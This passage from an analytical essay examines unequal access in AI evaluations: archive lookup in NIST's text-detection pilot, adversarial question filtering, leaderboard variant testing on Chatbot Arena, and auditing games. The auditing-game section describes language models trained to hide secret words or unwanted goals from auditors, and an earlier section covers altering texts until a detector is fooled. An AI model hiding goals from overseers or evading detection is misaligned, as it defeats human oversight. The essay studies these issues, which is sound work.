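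Two more details in the pilot's own documents suggest that its topics came from DUC. The sample file in NIST's *GenAI T2T Discriminators Evalplan* (2024), the rulebook for detector teams, belongs to a topic numbered D0701. DUC used the same style of numbering in 2007. For example, the slides of Dang (2007), *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007*, include topic D0715D, about the treaty banning land mines. NIST's rulebook for generator teams (2024) also required them to sign a DUC data agreement before uploading anything. NIST gave the topics new four-digit numbers in the test itself, but that does not prevent anyone from recognising the text.

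Outside researchers could get the 2007 material. According to NIST's *Past Data* (2002), a page about all the conferences, organisations that sign some agreements can get a password for files that include the human summaries. NIST's *DUC 2007 Past Data* offers that year's test data and results, partly on request. In *Multi-Document Summarization with Centroid-Based Pretraining* (2022), Puduppully, Jain and colleagues tested a summarisation program on 20 of the 45 DUC 2007 topics and had three linguists compare its output with the human reference summaries. So at least one outside group had some of these summaries two years before the pilot.

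All this is an inference from public documents. NIST may have reused the articles and topics from 2007 and had people write new summaries in 2024, in which case the old summaries would be useful only as examples of the same kind of writing.

But NIST had a practical reason to want the old summaries. A summary from 2007 was certainly written by a person, whereas someone hired to write one in 2024 might have used a chatbot. The drawback is that old text has had years to circulate.

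### What a detector with the archive could have done

Suppose a detector holds a share *q* of the human summaries and gives each one it recognises a score of 0. As long as it never gives a machine summary 0, it ranks every recognised text correctly against every machine summary, so the lookup formula from the previous section applies with the AUC in place of S. A detector with an unaided AUC of 0.70 and half the human summaries would reach 0.85. With all 180, it would reach 1.00 against any generator, even one that wrote exactly like NIST's summarisers. It could also get perfect Brier scores by treating every text missing from its file as machine-written. The file would hold only about 45,000 words.

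A team could have gained this advantage by accident. Training a detector for summaries requires many human-written summaries, and the DUC archive is an obvious place to get them. Engineers who used it in good faith would have trained their detector on the answers.

NIST's published rules guarded against only one of the two kinds of cheating. They barred generator teams from using NIST's publicly available data, which discouraged them from replaying an old human summary as their own. The detectors' rulebook has no such clause. It forbids training on the test set, but a team that did not know where the test set came from could break that rule without realizing it. Detector teams also signed a data usage agreement, which may have restricted their use of the archive. Replay was also easier to catch, because the copied summary and its original would both have been in the test set, where a simple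 search for duplicates would have found them.

There is no known case of lookup in the pilot, and the published results contain some evidence against its crudest form, in which a detector recognises all the human summaries and calls everything else machine-written. Such a detector would have been perfect against every generator. Iyer and colleagues list the last-round pairings in which a detector was nearly perfect on the AUC and both Brier scores. The most successful detector submission appears in that list against only 26 of the roughly 50 generator submissions.

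Another submission's scores imply that it flagged only one of the 180 human summaries, as a detector using lookup would. But it also passed every summary from four generator submissions as human, with full confidence. A detector that checked texts against the human summaries would have caught those. Subtler uses of the archive are harder to rule out. A detector that used it only to lower the scores of texts it recognised, and judged the rest in the ordinary way, could have had a high AUC without appearing on the list.

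Even a detector that never saw the test summaries might have benefited from the archive. Dang reports that ten assessors wrote all the human summaries for 2007, an average of 18 each. If the pilot used their work, its detectors had to distinguish ten people from a set of language models, and other summaries by the same assessors would have been good preparation. In that case, one could also conclude little about writers in general from the scores.

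The report's limitations section covers the narrow focus on summaries, the assumption that each text is wholly human or wholly machine-made, the cost of running larger tests, and detectors' possible bias towards certain patterns in human summaries. It does not mention that competitors might have had the human texts.

### Did the detectors improve?

NIST's evidence that detectors improved is that their AUCs tended to rise from each round to the next. Lee and Iyer also report a "win rate" for detectors, which rose from 52% to 56% and then 76%. But by their count, the third test set contained all 530 summaries from the second, which included all 104 from the first. Of the 180 human summaries in the last round, 100 had appeared in earlier rounds.

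The detector teams had downloaded the earlier sets and had months to study them. NIST did not give them the answers and forbade them to tune their systems on test data, but they could still have learned something from the scores on earlier submissions. The AUC is especially sensitive to this overlap because every comparison includes a human summary. For a typical pairing in the last round, 56% of the comparisons involved a human text the detector teams had received before. NIST could remove this complication by recalculating the last round's AUCs with only the 80 new human summaries and the 1,073 new machine ones.

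Some other things changed between rounds as well:

- Five of the 11 detector teams had left by the last round, and weaker teams may have been more likely to leave.
- The generators were different, and new ones may have been easier to detect.
- NIST pooled all submissions, so a team counted once for each one it sent. A single team supplied 92 of the 161 in the last round, compared with 8 of 50 in the first.

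The win rate is also flawed because it ignores a detector's Brier score on human texts. A detector "wins" against a generator if its AUC is above 0.5 and its Brier score on machine texts is below 0.25. A detector that gave every text a random score between 0.9 and 1 would always meet the second condition and would meet the first about half the time, while labeling every human text as machine-written. One real submission gave every text a score of 1. It would not have won, because its scores were all tied and its AUC was therefore exactly 0.5, but Lee and Iyer say that such submissions will have to be removed before anyone draws conclusions.

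The detectors may well have improved, since their builders had half a year of practice. To measure any improvement, NIST would have to run the old and new versions of each detector on the same unseen texts. It could not do that in the pilot, because the teams kept their systems.

### Recognising one's own output

A detector can also search a log of the generator's output for the text, as in the scheme of Krishna and colleagues. A team that entered both sides of the pilot had such a log for its own generators, and one team supplied more than half of all the generator submissions. If a team's generators produced half the machine summaries in a test set and its detector had an AUC of 0.70 on the others, marking its own summaries as machine-written would raise its overall AUC to 0.85.

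When NIST compared generators with detectors, it sensibly left out every pairing in which both came from the same team. This would not have stopped two teams from exchanging outputs, and it would not cover a company whose detector was tested on text that someone else had generated with its model. For example, NIST made its own 288 machine summaries with OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had entered a detector and kept a log of that text, it could have recognised all of them.

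A company that only wants to catch its own model's output can legitimately use a log of that output. But the log doesn't cover other models, including those that people run on their own computers, and NIST asked whether any machine had written the text. A contest that allows logs should at least report separate results for detectors that use them.

### Running the systems offline

In the pilot, detector teams ran their systems on their own computers. NIST forbade them to inspect the test texts by hand or let a system learn while processing them. It could ask the best teams what sources their systems had consulted, but otherwise it had to trust the teams to follow the rules.

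Alternatively, teams can hand over their software. PAN and ELOQUENT, two series of contests held at the European conference CLEF, took this approach in "Voight-Kampff", a joint task they launched in 2024. ELOQUENT teams used language models to write full texts from short descriptions, and PAN teams built the detectors. In the first year, each detector received one human text and one machine text and had to identify which was which, as Smith had proposed. The organisers switched to single texts the following year. Detector teams submitted their programs to a platform called TIRA, which ran them on hidden test data without internet access. The remaining risk was that a detector had been trained on similar articles, since the practice data drew on American news from 2021.

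NIST adopted the same principle for its next contest. In its plan for the 2026 GenAI Text Challenge, NIST (2026) asks generator and detector teams to submit their systems as containers (packages holding a program and everything it needs to run), which NIST then runs on its own servers. The plan also adds a new role, the prompter, who writes instructions that make the generators produce either accurate accounts or believable falsehoods. Detectors have to predict both whether a machine wrote each text and what share of the public would believe it.

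The plan also corrects the oddity in the pilot's scoring. A generator now scores best when a detector's AUC is close to 0.5, and NIST calls extreme misclassification an artefact of "over-deception". The challenge's web page, NIST's *GenAI*, still counts any AUC at or below 0.5 as a success, so NIST will need to reconcile the two documents.

Several of the new rules bear on unequal access:

| Rule in the 2026 plan | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
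|---|---|---|
| Containers run without a network, except for approved model interfaces | Searching the web or a remote log during the test | Searching files packed inside the container |
| The test set stays hidden, and NIST may never release it | Studying the test texts, or reusing them in a later round | Recognising texts that were public beforehand |
| Teams finish all training before they submit | Adapting a system to the test | Earlier training on the source of the test |
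| Teams declare their training data and knowledge sources | Undisclosed advantages, if teams are honest and know what they used | Whatever a commercial model's developer has not disclosed |
| NIST caps the number of submissions | Learning the answers from repeated scores | Whatever a team can learn within the cap |

The first row matters most for lookup. The plan requires teams to pack all "corpora, indexes, and resources" into the container, so a detector can include a library of texts. The library can't hold the whole web, but it doesn't need to if the team guesses the source of the human texts. The 45,000 words of human summaries from the pilot would fill well under a megabyte, and nobody would notice them beside a language model of several gigabytes.

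The plan allows teams to train on any publicly available data they can legally use. It does not repeat the pilot's ban on NIST's own public data. If NIST took its human texts from an old archive again, a team could include that archive in its container and declare it without breaking any of these rules. The plan does not state where the human texts will come from, which is sensible because teams would otherwise know what to include. However, this secrecy works only until somebody recognises the texts.

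Generators can also include collections of text, and systems that retrieve documents before they write are explicitly welcome under the plan. The plan sets no limit on how much of a retrieved document a generator may copy. A generator that returned human-written passages on the right topic would push detectors towards an AUC of 0.5, which the plan defines as success for generators. NIST could catch the more obvious cases by comparing each generator's output with the files in its container.

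The exception for model interfaces is also a risk, because NIST will let some systems call commercial models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, through connections it controls. Those systems can then draw on whatever the models retain from training. Some commercial interfaces can also search the web, so NIST would have to keep that feature off for the network rule to be effective. Under the plan, teams should not rely on any feature that NIST hasn't listed.

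Because NIST holds the containers, it could also make two checks that the plan does not spell out. It could run the first-phase detectors on the second-phase texts to find out whether later versions are actually better, and it could check for lookup by comparing each detector's accuracy on newly written and older human texts.

The challenge has fallen behind its timetable. The plan scheduled the two scored phases for July to October 2026. By late June, NIST had moved the practice run to September and October and listed the dates of both scored phases as to be determined.

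## Unequal knowledge of the opposing system

Even when a contest keeps its test text secret, a party can gain an advantage by studying its opponent. The most direct way is through transparent rounds, in which a party sees what the others did. Smith expected a system to learn more from these observations than from linguists' annotations, since the observations come from the task itself. Each round also provides another training example for beating a particular opponent. However, a party with many such rounds may do little better against other opponents, like the retrained reading-comprehension system.

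### What practice was worth against Grover

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) measured the value of such examples. They built Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and source. They turned copies of Grover into detectors and compared them with detectors based on other models. Each detector trained on 5,000 machine-written articles and 5,000 human ones, then judged 8,000 new articles. In one version of the test it judged articles one at a time, and in the other it had to tell a real article from a fake one with the same headline, as in Smith's proposal.

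| Detector | Parameters | Correct on single articles | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 79.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| FastText, which counts short word sequences | 11 million | 63.8% | 73.0% |

All these figures are for articles by the largest Grover generator. Zellers and colleagues then reduced the number of training examples from that generator. With 16 to 256 of them, accuracy on single articles stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. Replacing the missing examples with articles by a smaller Grover model raised accuracy to about 78%. It rose to about 92% as the share of examples from the largest generator grew, and to 98% with more than 5,000 examples.

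More training examples can therefore outweigh a large difference in detector quality. FastText is by far the crudest detector in the table, but if trained on 5,000 examples, it would beat a Grover detector trained on only a hundred.

Grover detectors also did better than others of the same size trained on the same number of examples. Zellers and colleagues suggest that this comes from how Grover generates text. It draws each word from only the most likely candidates, which together hold a share *p* of the probability. Human writers have no such cut-off. If their words followed Grover's probabilities, a text of *n* words would stay within the permitted set with probability $p^n$, which is under 2% for *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 100. Grover's own text always stays within it. A detector from the same family assigns similar probabilities, so it can locate the cut-off, while BERT models language differently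 and is worse at finding it. Detectors trained on the same number of examples can therefore still differ in how closely they are related to the generator.

The researchers also tuned the generator against each detector. For each pairing, they tried six values of *p* and kept the one that made detection hardest on a separate set of articles. The hardest value for BERT-Large was well below the hardest for the Grover detector of similar size, so any single fixed value would have favored one of them.

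A corrupter with full access to a detector can tailor each text to defeat it, not just adjust one setting. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) used a detector's internal calculations to alter machine-written texts one at a time until it accepted them as human. This worked on 99.3% of the texts, compared with 8.5% for adding quotation marks and attributions, which requires no access to the detector. However, the detector-guided alterations left the texts ungrammatical and full of nonsense, so they would not have fooled a person.

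### Detectors facing newer models

Practice against particular models still matters in 2026. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained a detector to judge images of passages from mathematical papers, using text from 15 language models. Two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, came out while they were preparing the paper. They tested the detector on both models before and after retraining it with 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of its training data. The detector's threshold allowed it to wrongly flag about one human passage in 20,000.

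| Test passages | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, proofs | 19.9% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prose | 22.1% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, proofs | 42.7% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prose | 27.1% | 60.4% |

At the same threshold, the detector caught 78% of proofs and 86% of prose by the leading models in its original training data. Each row in the table is based on only about 100 machine-written passages, so the percentages could be off by several points. Most of the gains are much larger than this possible error.

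The same practice helped another of Huang and colleagues' detectors much less. This detector reads a paper's LaTeX source, and its detection rate on Opus 5.5's prose rose from 41.5% to 42.0%. In a separate test, they removed one of four older models at a time from the training data. The LaTeX detector lost 11 points on proofs by the missing model, while the image detector lost 7. They suspect that the LaTeX detector had partly learned each model's markup habits, such as which symbols it puts around a formula. A printed page doesn't show these habits.

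Withholding an older model from the detector also reduced its performance far less than testing it on a new model did. The two tests used different thresholds and detector sizes, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who relied only on the first test would probably have overestimated the detector's performance on GPT-6 Astra.

Training on similar proofs also complicates the paper's main comparison. On proofs by leading models, SnapJudge detected 91.8% and Pangram 4, a commercial detector, detected 65.6% after the researchers adjusted its threshold. SnapJudge had trained on tens of thousands of proofs, including some by the models in the test. Pangram's developers had left mathematical prompts out of their own evaluation. Huang and colleagues also trained a detector on extracted text, the same kind of input that Pangram received, and it detected 87.7%. Reading images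 therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 26 points between SnapJudge and Pangram. The other 22 must come from other differences between the systems, and SnapJudge's training on similar proofs is an obvious candidate.

A few samples of a new model's writing are sometimes enough to adapt a detector to it. Sandhan and colleagues' own detector keeps an average "style" for human text and another for machine text. They adapted it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 without retraining by recalculating the machine average from about 25 samples of each model's writing, and detection improved substantially.

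Training on the opposing model's text doesn't always solve the problem. The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) looks for a particular irregularity in how sentences follow one another. On models absent from its training data, it was right about 92% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 69% for GPT-5. Adding GPT-5's text to the training data helped but didn't fully remove the weakness. Extra examples are of limited use if the new model doesn't produce the pattern the detector looks for.

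*LLMTrace* (2025) found that one of its detectors was better at detecting text from newer models. Across 29 generators, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed machine texts and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.11 with each later year of release. This is most likely because the older generators in the test were small models that seldom appeared in the detector's training data. For a second detector, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

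A detector's familiarity with the type of text can matter more than its familiarity with the generator. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained detectors on answers by ChatGPT and tested them on five small open models. On questions from the original collection, their best detector kept an AUC of at least 0.976 against every unseen model. Another detector's AUC fell to about 0.5 when the questions came from a different collection, whichever model had written the answers. Equal practice against the generator would still have left these two detectors with unequal experience, because only the first was tested on a familiar collection of questions.

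### Practice that nobody counted

The strongest evidence against the need for practice comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave general-purpose language models one document at a time, without examples or web access, and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower on human and AI stories written after the detectors' training data ended than on other fiction.

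In Smith's terms, these models had no transparent rounds. But their training data may well include a great deal of text by other language models, some of it labelled as such, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much. Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the laboratory behind a machine-written text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, while accuracy on texts from eight other laboratories was at most 35%. Greater exposure to the three big companies' text would produce this pattern. The researchers suggest imitation as the explanation, since the smaller laboratories may train their models on the big ones' output. For example, text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 was usually mistaken for Claude's.

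Before the contest, a general-purpose model may have been trained on thousands of texts from an established generator and none from a new one. An organiser therefore can't assume that competitors start with equal knowledge just because there are no practice rounds.

### Questions chosen to defeat one model

When a test is made of questions, the data supplier can know more about one of the tested systems than about the others. A supplier who wants a hard test may try each question on an existing model and keep only those the model gets wrong. This is called adversarial filtering, and it in effect gives the supplier transparent rounds against one of the systems that will later take the test.

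A small example shows how this distorts a comparison. Two models, A and B, each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both answer the same 700, each answers another 100 that the other misses, and neither can answer the last 100.

| Questions removed | Questions left | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Those A answers | 200 | 0% | 50% |
| Those B answers | 200 | 50% | 0% |
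| Those both answer | 300 | 33% | 33% |
| Those either answers | 100 | 0% | 0% |

A and B are equally good, but whichever one is used to filter the questions appears much worse. Filtering with both makes their scores equal again, but the test still isn't fair to every model. Suppose a later model, C, also answers 800 of the original questions, including 50 that neither A nor B could. C scores 50% on the final 100 questions while A and B score 0%, and readers may mistake this for progress.

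Real filters are less blunt. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a method called AFLite, which earlier researchers had used to build the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande. Phang and colleagues adapted it so that the test questions never influence the training of the filter. It works as follows:

1. Partly train the filtering model on the task, using a limited set of training questions.
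2. Use that model to turn every question into a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers on different random subsets of the training questions, with these numbers as their only input.
4. Have all 64 classifiers answer each test question, and record the share that are right.
5. Remove every test question on which at least 75% of them are right. A question that 48 classifiers answer correctly goes, while one that 47 answer correctly stays.
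6. Filter the training questions by a similar rule, and repeat from step 3 until a round removes few of them.

The researchers used each of 18 models as the filter on four datasets. Two of the datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. In most cases, the filter removed more than half the test questions in the first round. The researchers then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. They used separate copies of the models, which shared the filter's original training but had learned the task independently.

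Filtering made the tests harder. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Chance accuracy is about a third. The ranking of the 18 models also changed with the choice of filter. A model almost always fell several places when the filter was a copy of it with the same original training, and no model rose. Only the weakest models did not fall, because they were already at the bottom. A new version of a filtering model could therefore be at a disadvantage even though the supplier never tested that version. Phang and colleagues did not separately analyse more distant relatives, such as larger models from the same series.

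Some of the reshuffling was probably noise, since all 18 scores lie between 35% and 45% and a few questions can move a model several places. But noise would move models up as often as down, so it can't explain why the filter's own copies only fell.

Filtering also selected questions with disputed answers. Five people labelled each MNLI question. They agreed 88.5% of the time across the full set and 73.2% of the time on the questions that survived the strongest filter. Some of the surviving questions may be difficult, and others ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A ranking based on them depends heavily on whose answer the dataset treats as correct.

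Suppliers can also have people write questions while a model answers them on the spot, and reward the writers for each question it gets wrong. The ANLI dataset was built this way, with RoBERTa-Large as the opponent in its second and third rounds. In Phang and colleagues' tests, most models scored at about chance on those rounds. RoBERTa-Large, which gets about 90% on the unfiltered MNLI, scored markedly below chance. The evidence here is more limited, since only two of the 18 models had served as opponents in this way.

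All 18 models are small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. But the selection effect in the table of A and B doesn't depend on size. It arises whenever two models make partly different mistakes and the supplier has looked at only one model's mistakes.

### Auditing games

An auditing game gives one party much deeper access to its opponent. One group trains a model to hide something, such as a secret word or an unwanted goal, and auditors try to discover it. Some auditors can only chat with the model, while others can inspect its parameters (weights) or search its training data.

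The auditors' results are weak evidence about which access matters. Suppose four teams investigate the same model. Three have its weights and training data, the fourth has only a chat interface, and only the fourth fails. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams would also differ in skill, software and hours worked, any of which could explain the failure. And because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, no one could tell from the result which of the two had helped.

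Isolating the effect of access requires keeping the auditor the same. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes games in which the auditor is a language model. In the simplest, the target gives hints about a secret word but has learned never to say it. In the basic condition, the auditor reads one prompt and the target's reply, then guesses the word. In other conditions, it also receives information from tools, such as a list of words extracted from the target. The researchers designed the comparison so that only this information differs. They can also repeat it many times, which would be very expensive with human teams. The result applies only to that auditor, though, and a more capable one might need less help or make better use of it.

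Deeper access doesn't always matter. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model audited clinical prediction networks in which the researchers had planted certain patterns. It needed only a calculator and the ability to query the networks, so a vendor could allow such an audit without handing over the weights. These networks are not language models, so the finding may not carry over to hidden goals in language models. In the same study, a few lines of code did as well as the auditor once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. A hint about the type of flaw may therefore help an auditor more than access to the weights, so organisers who compare auditors need to give them all the same briefing.

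### Making knowledge of opponents comparable

The basic condition for comparing rival distinguishers or corrupters is that each gets the same number of transparent rounds against the same opponents. Differences in the final scores then partly reflect how well each system learns from practice, which is fair to compare. A single number of rounds can still favour one kind of system. In the Grover experiment, for example, the winner after 100 examples might have been different from the winner after 5,000. Testing every system at several points, say after 0, 25, 250 and 5,000 examples, would be more informative. Smith similarly suggested that researchers report how the score changes over time for systems that adapt during the test.

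Suppliers of questions should filter against several models or none. Phang and colleagues expected a mixture of filters to reduce the unfairness to any one model, but they did not test this, and they noted that it would not solve the problem of disputed answers. As the example of model C shows, the models used for filtering would also still be at a disadvantage to the other models. The supplier should therefore mark the filtering models' scores or leave them out of the ranking. An unfiltered version of the test, with scores for all the same models, would show how much the filter changed the ranking.

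Finally, evaluators should report with each score how many examples of the opponent's work the system had, whether it shares its original training with the opponent, and whether anyone chose the questions by testing a related model. For the best detector of Grover's articles, the entry would read "92%, after training on 5,000 labelled articles by the same generator, using a detector from the same family". Readers would then know not to expect 92% against a generator whose articles the detector had not been trained on.

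## Unequal feedback on a public leaderboard

On a public leaderboard, a company can submit a model, look at its score, change the model and submit again. A company that does this privately 27 times has an advantage over one that submits once, even if nobody has seen the test in advance. The longest argument about this concerns Chatbot Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023. Its organisers later renamed it LMArena, and it now belongs to a company called Arena.

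Rankings like Arena's influence even people who doubt them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. They preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed questions.

### From prompt to rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

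Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings *R*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4%. The software computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that have never been matched against each other can still be compared through shared opponents.

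Arena's visitors both supply the data and do the judging. They make up their prompts on the spot, so no company owns the questions in advance, which is close to what Smith wanted. The inequality at Arena is between companies competing in the same role, some of which get far more feedback than others.

### An audit by competitors

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles, Arena's term for comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Smith is one of the 13 authors. The two lead authors worked at Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere. Both Cohere and Smith's employer, the Allen Institute for AI, have models on the leaderboard. The authors disclose that the study began after Cohere's researchers noticed that one of their models was getting few battles. They still had an interest in showing that the leaderboard favours bigger companies,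 so their counts deserve more trust than their accusations. The organisers replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Arena removed private tests from the data it published, so the auditors used a script to ask the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. The script collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. It found 64 private models that it could attribute to a provider, plus 14 of unknown origin. Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

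Models can misidentify their own developer. Several of the private systems identified themselves as ChatGPT to the script, although the auditors attributed them to Arena's own research. The period also ended just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, so Meta's total may have been unusually high. Even so, most of Meta's variants named Meta or Llama dozens of times, and error is unlikely to account for the whole gap between Meta's 27 variants and the one or two from smaller companies.

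### The best of many equal variants

Suppose a company tests *N* equally good variants of a model. Their ratings will still differ by luck, because each is based on a limited number of votes. If the company publishes only the highest rating, luck will probably have inflated it.

Let σ be the standard error of each rating, and treat the errors as independent and normally distributed. The probability that all *N* ratings fall less than *x* standard errors above the true value is $\Phi(x)^N$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With φ as the normal density, the highest rating will on average exceed the true one by

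$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

The integral is 1.54 for ten variants and 2.00 for 27. To convert these values into Arena points, Singh and colleagues estimate σ as about $347/\sqrt{n}$ after *n* votes on evenly matched pairs, which gives 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000.

| Equal variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each |
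|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

These gains are small on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, but scores at the top of a leaderboard are close together. If a company tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes each and its rival submitted only once, the company would, on average, rank above the rival even if its model were really 10 points worse.

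The two sides disagree less about identical variants than the tone of their exchange suggests. Singh and colleagues use the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is too high for this few variants. For 50 variants, it gives 17.7 points, compared with 14 from the exact calculation and about 11 from LMArena's own simulation.

### When the variants differ in quality

The disagreement is larger when variants differ in quality, as real ones do. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, the variants had an average rating of 1200, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points above that average. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that earlier simulation, the organisers objected that it drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked,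 and that this width determined the answer.

The published version answers part of the objection by simulating individual votes and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them. But it still assumes how much the variants differ in quality. By the calculation above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, roughly four times what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes.

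The organisers' other objection is more important. They argue that if some variants really are better, helping a company find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an example, and luck adds error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The combined standard deviation is 21, so the top score will be about 42 points above the average. Luck accounts for only 9% of the combined variance and, on average, the same share of the winner's lead, so about 38 of the 42 points are real and 4 are luck.

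This matters little to someone choosing a model to use, as long as the company releases the variant it tested. That variant is better, at least at pleasing Arena's visitors. But it is a problem for anyone who reads the ranking as a comparison of how well companies build models. A rival with equally good variants but only one submission has to choose without the votes, and may pick an average one. Its model then scores 38 points lower because the rival lacked feedback.

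Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

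LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. Each interval extends about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between two copies is unremarkable. But this does not answer the complaint, because choosing the higher-scoring copy raises the reported score even when the gap is due to chance. The 38-point gap between the different versions is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. With only two pairs, the experiment shows that the gain is possible, but it provides little evidence of its usual size.

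### Do later votes remove the luck?

LMArena also argued that any bias from selection quickly disappears, because the model keeps receiving votes from new visitors after its release. The rate depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it pools them with the new ones, a 13-point gain from luck in the first 3,000 votes shrinks to about 6 points after another 3,000, and to just over 1 after another 27,000. If it discards the old votes, the gain disappears on average as soon as the new ones come in.

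At the time of the audit, Arena could announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes cast before its release. The score companies advertised at launch was therefore the one most affected by selection. In its reply, LMArena promised that scores for models from companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel would be marked as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes.

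Fresh votes remove only the luck. They leave in place the real advantage of having chosen the variant that visitors liked best.

### Was the policy secret?

Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, did publish a section on evaluating unreleased models, which allowed providers to test them anonymously. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the section on his blog that April. The quoted passage does not mention testing many variants at once and publishing one. LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that the old wording had not made it clear.

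LMArena also denied giving anyone preferential treatment, saying that any company could submit as many variants as it liked while there was capacity. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues found six for Cohere. They say they submitted private variants for their study and that Cohere had never tested privately before.

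"The Leaderboard Illusion" found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers had known private testing was available. Lack of money would also explain this, because few universities can afford to train 27 versions of a large model. Even if every provider had the same right to submit variants, those that could afford to make them would benefit most.

### The Llama 4 entry

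Meta's Llama 4 entry raised a separate problem, because the model on the leaderboard was not the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers criticised Meta for not making it clear enough that its entry, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, had been customised to appeal to human voters. They also said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

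A real gain of 38 points is no use to someone who cannot get the variant that earned it, which undermines the defence that private testing helps the public find good models. The audit does not show which of Meta's 27 codenamed variants, if any, became the experimental entry.

### Who receives the conversations

A company whose model takes part in a battle can also learn from the conversation. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it receives every prompt that Arena sends. At the time of the audit, a company whose model ran elsewhere could request 20% of the data from its model's battles.

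Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models had played:

| Provider or group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those two companies' | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but the audit counted a model as fully open-source only if its licence was also permissive. Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, so two companies can have copies of that prompt.

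LMArena objected that the study undercounted open models. Using its own statistics, it put their share at 40.9%, and it said the study's figure of about 9% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call "open". LMArena did not dispute that two companies had received more data than 83 open-weight models combined.

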